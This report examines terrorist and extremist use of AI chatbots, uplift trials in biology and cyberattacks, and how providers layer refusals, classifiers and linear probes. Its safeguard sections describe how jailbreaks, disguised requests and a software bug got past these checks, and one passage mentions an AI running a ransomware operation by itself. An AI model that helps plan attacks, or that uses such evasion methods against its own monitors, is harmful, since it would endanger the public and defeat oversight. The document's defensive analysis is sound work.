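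Rebecca Hersman, an American national security expert, made a similar point in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). She said such interviews are imperfect on their own but much more valuable alongside other intelligence. AI companies can see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies have secret reports, and researchers talk to people who were there. Hersman has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company staff could combine this information.

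The accounts also describe the use of AI models that companies have since replaced several times. The interviews in Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, but the interviewees were describing the time before they left. Most of their accounts concern 2023 and 2024, and AFP reports that only one person could speak about 2025. A newer model would probably be more useful to a unit of trained staff, since it knows more and makes fewer mistakes. But AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then, and Juelich did not test whether the group's methods still work.

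It is unclear how far beyond Nigeria this kind of organised use has spread. Juelich infers that other ISIS affiliates probably received similar training, because ISIS shares technical skills across its provinces. The German broadcaster DW reported that researchers who analysed drone use in Mali by Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, a group linked to al-Qaeda, believe the group used AI to help modify its drones.

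### Individual plots in Europe and North America

People planning attacks alone may also turn to chatbots. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings and forensic reports increasingly contain chat logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions, approval of their ideas or a justification for an attack, according to DW.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026), also from the ICCT, analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters used chatbots. It leaves out propaganda and focuses on how AI helps people prepare. Little is publicly known about some of the known cases. In August 2026, Canadian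 police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack, and alleged that the teenager had used AI in the "potential planning". Two months later, most details were still secret.

A broader tracker from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, lists over 30 publicly known cases in which someone involved in terrorist, extremist or mass violence got practical help from an AI. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, reports that the cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of those deaths might have happened without AI. If a man who already had a gun and a target asked a chatbot one question and then killed ten people, his case could add ten deaths to the total even if the answer made no difference.

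People planning attacks have used AI in fairly consistent ways. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a database of the year's plots and attacks in which people used AI for planning. They used it to learn about subjects from keeping a plan secret to making explosives, to create pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their tactics in conversation with a chatbot that responded to their situation.

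In one of the best known cases, a serving American special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said a week later that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms. The local sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. The soldier also had long military experience, so he is a poor example of AI enabling an unskilled person to build a bomb, although he evidently found the chatbot convenient.

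In May 2025, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. He believed that people should not be brought into existence without their consent, a view close to that of the nihilists whom some analysts consider most likely to want mass death. An FBI affidavit cited records from an AI chat program showing that he had asked it about explosives. But the FBI also alleged that another man, who shared his views, had sent him large quantities of chemicals, help that a chatbot could not have given. That man died in custody before a trial, so no court tested the allegation.

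In both cases the records show that the attacker consulted an AI and roughly what about, but not what he would have done without it. He might have found the same information through a web search, failed and tried something simpler, or given up. GNET analysed three public cases and found none in which AI had provided a capability or technique that would have been difficult to get by other means. Three is a very small number, and GNET was unsure whether at least two of the cases counted as terrorism. Glazzard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about research and planning, where they see gains in efficiency rather than new capabilities. They add that a chatbot's invented facts may mislead terrorists, as they do other users.

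A person may be unable to find or use information even when it is available outside chatbots. Juelich told AFP that former fighters saw two new things in chatbots compared with the internet: step-by-step instruction and the chance to ask specific questions. A lone attacker has no experienced colleague to ask, and would benefit most from a substitute for one. The plotters in the Small Wars Journal database used chatbots in much this way. For such a person, the effort saved might determine whether a plan gets beyond fantasy. Nobody can tell from the case files how often that happens, because they would need to know what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

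### The cases nobody counts

Trends in these lists are also hard to interpret. The number of recorded cases rose in 2025, when attacks and foiled plots in several countries involved AI. But far more people were using chatbots by then, so more attackers would have used them even if AI gave them no advantage. Police had also learned to look for chat logs. The increase could therefore come from more attackers, more AI use among the same number of attackers, or better record-keeping.

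The lists leave out anyone who asked for help, was refused and gave up. That person commits no attack and probably never appears in a police file unless the provider reports the conversation. Court records therefore show mostly the cases in which safeguards failed. Suppose that 1,000 people with violent plans ask a chatbot for help in a year, that it refuses 950 of them, and that 900 of those give up their plans. A researcher who later read the files on ten attackers who had received help would find that the safeguard had failed in every case. Former Boko Haram members said that chatbots sometimes refused them and that the refusals were manageable, but they had trainers, colleagues and plenty of time. A lone attacker usually lacks these, so their accounts don't show how refusals affect lone attackers.

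Other omissions lead to an undercount. Police may never examine the phone of an attacker who dies, or may keep what they find secret while a case is open. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer creates no record at an AI company. Users of hosted models do leave records, and Glazzard and colleagues point out that using a chatbot can give the authorities advance warning or evidence of a terrorist's plans. Some of the plots on these lists may have failed partly because the plotter used AI.

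### Propaganda and recruitment

For the past three to four years, groups such as ISIS and al-Qaeda have used AI mainly to produce videos, memes, podcasts and disinformation, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*. They also use it to translate and transcribe existing material, which lets a small media team reach readers in more languages. *Voice of Khorasan*, an English-language magazine of the ISIS branch in Afghanistan and neighbouring countries, has encouraged its readers to use AI tools.

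The same branch attracted wide attention in 2024 with a news bulletin read by an AI-generated presenter. GNET found that such bulletins did not become an established method, and that extremists still made and shared most of their material with ordinary audio, video and image software. One reason may be that jihadists care about authentic religious authority, which a synthetic preacher lacks. Glazzard and colleagues cite earlier research on the risk that a group relying on AI could lose legitimacy with its own supporters. That concern applies much less to planning a raid. A former Boko Haram commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI", and apparently saw no conflict between his faith and using AI.

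People outside terrorist groups can spread hateful material in the same way. On 29 July 2024, an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Less than three hours later, an account on X posted an AI-generated picture of knife-wielding men in traditional Muslim dress beside a crying child. The picture had around 900,000 views, according to *Technology Evolves the Tactics*, a publication from the British security research centre CREST. Others used AI to make songs with violent lyrics and an invitation to an anti-immigration rally. The view count is evidence of how quickly such a picture can spread, but not of how many people it persuaded or how many would have seen an ordinary photograph with the same caption.

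Glazzard and colleagues doubt that terrorists will soon use AI to recruit on a much larger scale, though experiments in which AI changes people's opinions might suggest it. People ignore most of what they see, interpret the rest through what they already believe, and are influenced by friends and family. AI also lets everyone else produce more material, including the authorities trying to discourage recruits, so terrorists face more competition for attention. CSIS gives propaganda more weight and expects it to be among terrorists' most important uses of AI, but it too predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

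A chatbot that recruits people by talking to them would be a bigger change, since a human recruiter can hold only a few conversations at a time. Researchers have not yet shown that anyone can automate radicalisation this way. In the closest well-documented case, which involved no terrorist group, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with an AI "girlfriend" called Sarai, whose replies encouraged him, and a British court later convicted him of treason. But he had created Sarai only that December, when he already wanted to kill the Queen, and the court heard that he had applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting close to the royal family.

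## Does AI let unskilled people do what only experts could?

A common objection to restricting AI is that anything dangerous it could explain is already on the internet. If so, a refusal delays an attacker by a few minutes of searching and denies honest users a useful answer. Demonstrations cannot settle whether this is true. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to a White House office building. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) reports that they held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and that Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. His briefing showed officials that the chatbot could explain a great deal, but not what he would have found with a search engine.

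An uplift trial tests whether people do a task better with AI and the internet than with the internet alone. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to one of these two conditions and give everyone the same task. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. If everything useful were online and easy to find, both groups would do about equally well. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, which is one reason police files are poor evidence of uplift.

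The same result can sound large or small. If 2% of the internet group and 6% of the AI group succeed, AI has tripled the success rate, but only four more people in a hundred have succeeded. The participants also don't intend to hurt anyone, and they either work on a harmless substitute or stop at a written plan. In many trials the researchers switch off some of the model's safeguards, so the score measures what the model can do rather than what a stranger could get from the public version.

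### Trials on paper

Two trials from 2024 found little effect. In one, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked experts, students and novices to plan a biological attack on paper. Plans written with a chatbot's help were not significantly better than plans written without it. Scores were slightly higher with one of the two models and slightly lower with the other. But the participants used public versions that refused some requests, so RAND was testing the models and their safeguards together.

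OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. AI raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Both gains were small enough to be due to chance, but if they were real, AI helped the biologists more than the students.

Both results are out of date because the models are long obsolete. Research typically lags behind the models in this way. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a meeting of over 50 experts at which one participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

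In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the gain from using Claude as notable and says it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. With groups that small, however, one or two unusually able people can change the average. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reviewed seven AI companies and listed no such trial at the six other than Anthropic.

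The Virology Capabilities Test, also from 2025, measures what AI models can do without a human user. The model answers practical questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong by picking out every correct statement from a list. The best model of the time scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialities. The experts averaged only about 22%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except an AI or a colleague. This weakens the objection that the information is already online. If trained virologists with a search engine could not find most of the answers in that time, a novice would be unlikely to find them easily.

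The British government tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI to write instructions for a sensitive virology experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet. By 2025, AI was clearly improving the instructions beginners could write, but this result does not show whether they could carry them out.

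### Tacit knowledge

Much of what a skilled person knows is tacit. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) defines tacit knowledge as skills and insights that people find difficult to document or teach because they come from experience, context or muscle memory. The Boko Haram motorcyclists still lacked this knowledge after an AI had explained the trench jump to them.

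Researchers distinguish several kinds of tacit knowledge. One is judgement that experts could write down but rarely do. Another is muscle memory, which comes from repeating a hand movement many times, and for which a written description is a poor substitute. A third is knowledge spread across a team whose members each know a part. An AI that has learned from many scattered accounts of an experiment may be able to supply the unwritten judgement, but its user would still need to practise the hand movements.

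Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think people rely too much on this barrier. They say a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse would need only basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields that American universities awarded in 2022, and an annual competition in which 7,500 students, some still at school, engineer biological systems.

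Nearly all of those students had teachers and a working laboratory. A lone attacker would have neither, so we cannot infer from the figures how far someone could get with AI as their only teacher.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site put 153 novices in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most of the novices were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no biology teaching. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

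All participants could search the internet and watch videos. Half of them, 77 people chosen at random, could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

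Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to the main result.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only nine people succeeded in total. The result is statistically consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they found, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

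The partial results favour AI. Hong and colleagues followed the participants through 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is only suggestive.

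Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

Most specialists had expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected predictions of the outcome from 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is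 for a beginner.

The trial was easier than an attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, some of which they simplified. It was harder in other ways, because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get better at using AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost at $1.9 million and says the study took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the novices were in the laboratory.

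### Why AI helps more on paper than in the laboratory

In February 2026, the same month as the Active Site results, Zhang and colleagues published a trial that seemed to point the other way. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that needed only a computer. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they did better on seven of eight sets of problems.

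The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. They nevertheless beat the experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. That comparison favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had at most half an hour per question. The AI did better alone on many of the sets. In one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone and 25% when novices used them.

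Part of the gap between the two trials arises because the same proportional improvement is harder to detect when success is rare. Suppose that a laboratory task requires a correct plan, and that beginners who have one carry it out successfully one time in ten. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 30% to 60%, the chance of completing the task rises from 3% to 6%. AI doubles the success rate both on paper and in the laboratory. But in groups of 77 people, a written test would show about 23 successes without AI and 46 with it, which is a clear difference, while the laboratory would show about two and five, which could easily be due to chance.

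Written problems are also tidier than real experiments, whose results are often ambiguous or contradictory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) warns that tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss this. A novice may not know which details to mention to the AI, or notice when its answer is wrong.

Wrong answers explain a good deal of the Active Site result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI, concentrating on one task that began with choices a person could make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had chosen correctly but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that the rest had failed at the practical work. The notebooks showed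 that many had ordered both right and wrong components, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 had begun their last attempt with a plan that could work. Counting only those 29, the success rate for the practical work was as high as 41%, compared with 21% in the original analysis.

The 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who planned well may also have been more careful workers. Still, the reanalysis changes what the trial implies about future models. A better model would help a lot if the main obstacle was bad advice, but little if it was poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices. These models also cope better with the badly worded questions that beginners ask.

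AISI is more confident that AI gives novices practical help. In its own studies, novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But its report gives no figures for those studies and no comparison with people who had only the internet. The link it found between consulting AI more and succeeding also conflicts with Active Site's finding.

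### Trials of 2026 models

Anthropic has continued to run written trials, now mostly with scientists. In one, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write complete instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the instructions for 18 possible errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that people using Claude Mythos Preview, its newest model at the time, made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete set of instructions, and the best attempt contained two of the 18 errors.

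Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to judge how much the model could help them. Several independently concluded that it helped most in subjects the user knew least about. One expert suggested that it may only seem more helpful there because people don't notice its mistakes.

A later model, Claude Mythos 5, did better in an exercise about defending crops from an engineered plant disease. Six biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI. Three of the biologists were plant disease experts, including two world leaders on the disease in question, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three teams that had a plant disease expert. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is the clearest sign so far that AI can replace specialist knowledge,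 but the generalists were still skilled biologists, and no team worked without AI for comparison.

Non-experts got less usable help. Five teams of non-experts used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe and reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work. Anthropic had the plans examined, and every one had critical gaps. As in the laboratory trial, people's sense of how much AI has helped them is evidently a poor guide to whether their plan would work.

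In August 2026, Anthropic nonetheless concluded that its model Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". This conclusion, from the company that sells the model, contradicts the objection that the information is already online. The published evidence behind such judgements comes mainly from written exercises and expert opinion. Writing in November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described larger gains in the laboratory as something future trials might find.

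Novices may also stop needing hands-on laboratory skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 model, could carry out alone. Automated laboratories could one day do the same work physically. Novices would then face a different obstacle from lack of skill, because the laboratories' owners would decide who could use them.

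### From a trial to a risk estimate

A company may know that its AI model helps ten more students in a hundred finish a task, but not how many people might die as a result. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, tries to connect the two. Righetti, who was later a senior author on the Active Site trial, models what he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic.

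The model extends the expected-harm formula. Righetti starts with the number of people at each of three levels of education and estimates what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop, and how many would try each year. He then estimates that an attack has about a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people.

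He compares the present with a future in which AI can competently coach people through both laboratory work and planning. He would consider that future to have arrived if a randomised trial showed that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

| Estimate | Without an AI coach | With an AI coach and no new safeguards |
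|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attack | 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) |
| The same chance according to 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths according to the reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Expected deaths are an average over many imagined years, most with no deaths and a few with a disaster. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, which is OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm". Safeguards could bring the risk back down.

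The ranges matter as much as the central figures, because with an AI coach the annual chance could be anywhere from about one in 700 to one in eight. The least certain input is how many capable people would try. Righetti assumes that about one in three million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try each year, and there are too few past cases to check this. If the true rates for all three groups were ten times higher, the estimated risk would be roughly ten times higher too. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating the risk.

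The Active Site trial did not come close to meeting Righetti's test, since the AI group did no better on simpler tasks. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Before the forecasters knew the trial's result, their median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. The median fell to 0.2% when they learned how little AI had helped.

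The forecasters also said how the results of a future trial would change their estimate. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the novices could do the work, it would be 1.3%. But they predicted that only 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly models improve on written tests.

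Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who gave a much higher figure. They saw a chance of more than 10% that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. But the question covered armies as well as terrorists, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The estimates concern such different events that they hardly conflict.

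Hersman and Nelson argue that companies and their advisers concentrate too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect terrorist groups, states, chemical weapons and improvised explosives. A test about viruses is a poor measure of the risk from chemical weapons, because making them involves entirely different steps. Someone who uses AI for a chemical or explosive attack today may also be preparing for a biological one later.

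Anthropic tested Mythos Preview less extensively for chemical weapons than for biology, which is consistent with the complaint. More than a dozen experts tested the model's biology capabilities, and the company also ran several trials and automated tests. For chemical weapons, it relied on two experts. Righetti calls his scenario narrow and says that anthrax and state programmes need separate analysis.

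The potential death toll from a contagious virus is a good reason to study viruses first, but studies should also cover explosives, because the people who have used AI in attacks have mostly asked about ordinary weapons. A lone attacker also needs much less help to build a bomb than to make a virus, so AI could make a difference with bombs sooner.

### Cyberattacks

An attacker gets faster feedback from software than from biology. A program runs or fails within seconds, often with a message explaining why, and trying again takes almost no effort. An experiment with living cells can take days to fail and may leave a beginner with no idea of the cause. Hacking also requires tacit knowledge, but little of it is manual skill, and an AI agent can type commands and read the results without human help.

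The same speed makes AI's abilities easier to measure. Researchers can build a practice network, let an AI attack it and have a program check whether the attack worked. AISI usually has each model attempt each task ten times, while Active Site needed 153 people and eight weeks to run its trial once. In September 2026, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* also reported that risks are harder to assess in bioscience than in cybersecurity.

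AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year's experience. By late 2025, they completed half. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one task that normally requires more than ten years' experience.

AISI also measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In early 2023, models working without help could complete tasks of less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they could complete tasks of more than an hour. The length doubled about every eight months, and AISI thinks the true doubling time may be shorter. How much a model helps an attacker also depends on the software tools and instructions used with it. When AISI's staff spent two weeks improving these for one model, its score rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it could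 match its earlier performance with about 13% of the computing power.

Long attacks were harder for the models. In one practice network, an AI had to complete nine stages. AISI published results for the first three, and models increasingly completed the easiest but rarely the other two. These tests covered models released up to October 2025, and later models are considerably stronger. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

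AISI's cyber figures measure what an AI can do alone, so they do not strictly measure uplift, which is how much the AI adds to what a person could already do. The two are close for an unskilled user, because someone who cannot write an attack program gains nearly everything the AI can do unaided. An expert mainly saves time. The practice networks used in testing are also simpler than a real company's network, where security staff may notice an intruder and respond.

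Some evidence comes from real crimes rather than laboratory studies. In August 2025, Anthropic described a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write or fix the core parts of the program without Claude's help. This is close to a documented case of AI giving an unskilled person an expert's ability, although Anthropic had to infer what the seller could have done alone. In July 2026, an AI went further and ran a ransomware operation by itself.

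Unskilled criminals can do damage even with familiar techniques, because many organisations are slow to fix known security flaws. But the criminals still have to collect a ransom and launder the money without being caught.

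## What safeguards can a company build into an AI it runs itself?

A company that hosts its own model can intervene at several points before a harmful question leads to a harmful act. It can train the model to refuse, check questions and answers with separate programs called classifiers, look for patterns across an account's conversations, have an employee read the suspicious ones, and close the account. Companies combine these safeguards because each one fails fairly often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the protections for the model GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals by the model, classifiers, and "offline detection", which looks for misuse separately from the live conversation.

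### One request, layer by layer

If someone asks a hosted model how to produce a restricted chemical in larger quantities, the first obstacle is refusal training. This training mostly teaches the model to use judgement, but a company can add a few absolute rules. Amodei writes that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, consists mainly of broad principles with a few hard prohibitions. One of them forbids help with CBRN weapons. An absolute rule is useful against people who lie about their purpose, because no story about a secret government project is supposed to change the model's answer.

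Refusal training stops people who ask directly for dangerous help, and it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. It is much weaker against jailbreaks. In one of Anthropic's tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with no other protection.

The next safeguard is a classifier, which may check the request before the model answers and the answer as the model writes it. It can cut off an answer that becomes dangerous partway through. It can also catch a request that the model failed to refuse, but only if its rules cover the subject. Anthropic built its strongest classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A Boko Haram commander asking how to jump a trench on a motorcycle would not trigger them, so stopping him would depend on the other safeguards.

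Some plans become visible only across several conversations, when questions that look harmless on their own form a pattern. OpenAI says that for Astra it improved how its safeguards use this wider context. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A warning from account monitoring can therefore make the model stricter the next time that person asks. Monitoring helps little against new users, who have no history, and a provider cannot see what the same person asks another company's model.

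A human reviewer can recognise when a program has mistaken a novelist's research or a chemistry course for attack planning. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they read conversations that users thought were private. The user may also have received an answer before a reviewer sees the conversation. Suspending the account then prevents further help, but the user keeps what they have learned and can try to open another account unless the company checks identities.

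### Why several weak layers can beat one strong one

If three layers of defence each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, an attack gets past all three only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. A single layer that misses 5% would let through about six times as many. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare a layered defence to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which something can pass through only where the holes line up.

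The calculation fails if the layers share a weakness. Suppose that 5% of attacks fool all three layers for the same reason, while each layer still misses 20% overall. More than 5% of attacks succeed, and the three layers are no better than the single good one. Real attackers make this worse because they don't choose attacks at random, but keep trying until something works and then use it again.

Classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share blind spots. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Anthropic's models. Two classifiers of different sizes tended to rate the same exchanges as dangerous, so combining them helped only modestly. A third detector used the guarded model's internal calculations instead of its text, and its errors overlapped less with theirs.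 Combining it with one of the classifiers stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

Layers can also depend on one another. If an account monitor relies on the classifier's warnings, anything the classifier misses also gets past the monitor and never reaches the human reviewer, so one mistake disables three of the company's four layers. The connections between layers can fail too. During Anthropic's tests, Sharma and colleagues found that harmful text had reached participants even though the classifier worked correctly. A software error had let them receive up to 128 more tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, after the classifier flagged an answer.

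Even an imperfect classifier can make a successful jailbreak less useful, because disguising a conversation to get past it also makes the model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on Claude Opus 4, using difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They warn that the large difference between the two suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

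Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrate on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. They argue that a novice trying to build a complex weapon needs detailed help with most of the steps, and that the help must be reliable because the novice can't check it. So a safeguard could let some answers through and still prevent the project. This reasoning applies better to biological weapons than to the cases police have seen so far, in which someone with an ordinary weapon may have wanted only one or two answers.

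### Training a classifier from written rules

The rules for Anthropic's classifiers are also called a constitution, but they are a separate document from Claude's. They describe in ordinary language which subjects to block and which to allow. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons example, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

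The developers turn these rules into a classifier in several steps:

1. They ask a language model without refusal training to invent requests in each allowed and forbidden category, and then to write harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. They remove examples in which that model refused by accident.
3. They translate and reword the examples and add known jailbreak methods, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms.
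4. They have a model invent new attacks and add these as well.
5. They mix in a large collection of harmless requests, and train a smaller language model to tell the two groups apart.

The allowed list matters as much as the forbidden one, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. Writing the rules in plain language also lets a company respond quickly to a new danger, since it can add a category, generate new examples and retrain. The disadvantage is that the classifier's performance depends almost entirely on the rules and the generated examples, so it is likely to miss a route to a weapon that neither covers.

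The first system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. With every token, the answer classifier made a new estimate, based on the text so far, of whether the complete answer would be harmful. This let the company show users an answer as the model wrote it, as chatbots normally do, and still stop it partway.

### What classifiers cost

An early version blocked so many harmless requests that it was impractical. The improved version of January 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 380,000 more of them.

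Testers also found ways to make a request and its answer each look harmless when checked separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computing than the pair.

Checking in two stages made up for the extra computation. A small classifier that needs little computing power examines everything and sends anything suspicious to a larger one. The small classifier can be overcautious because a false alarm leads only to a second check. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

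In the final design, a "linear probe" replaces the small classifier. As a model produces each token, it also produces long lists of internal numbers called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each of these by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

**Estimated chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)**

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, the developers average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. They also count most heavily the points where the score most strongly indicates harm. Otherwise the probe would learn to treat the harmless opening of a dangerous conversation as dangerous.

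A probe takes little compute because it reuses what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a classifier examines it, and the final score combines the two results, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

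| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
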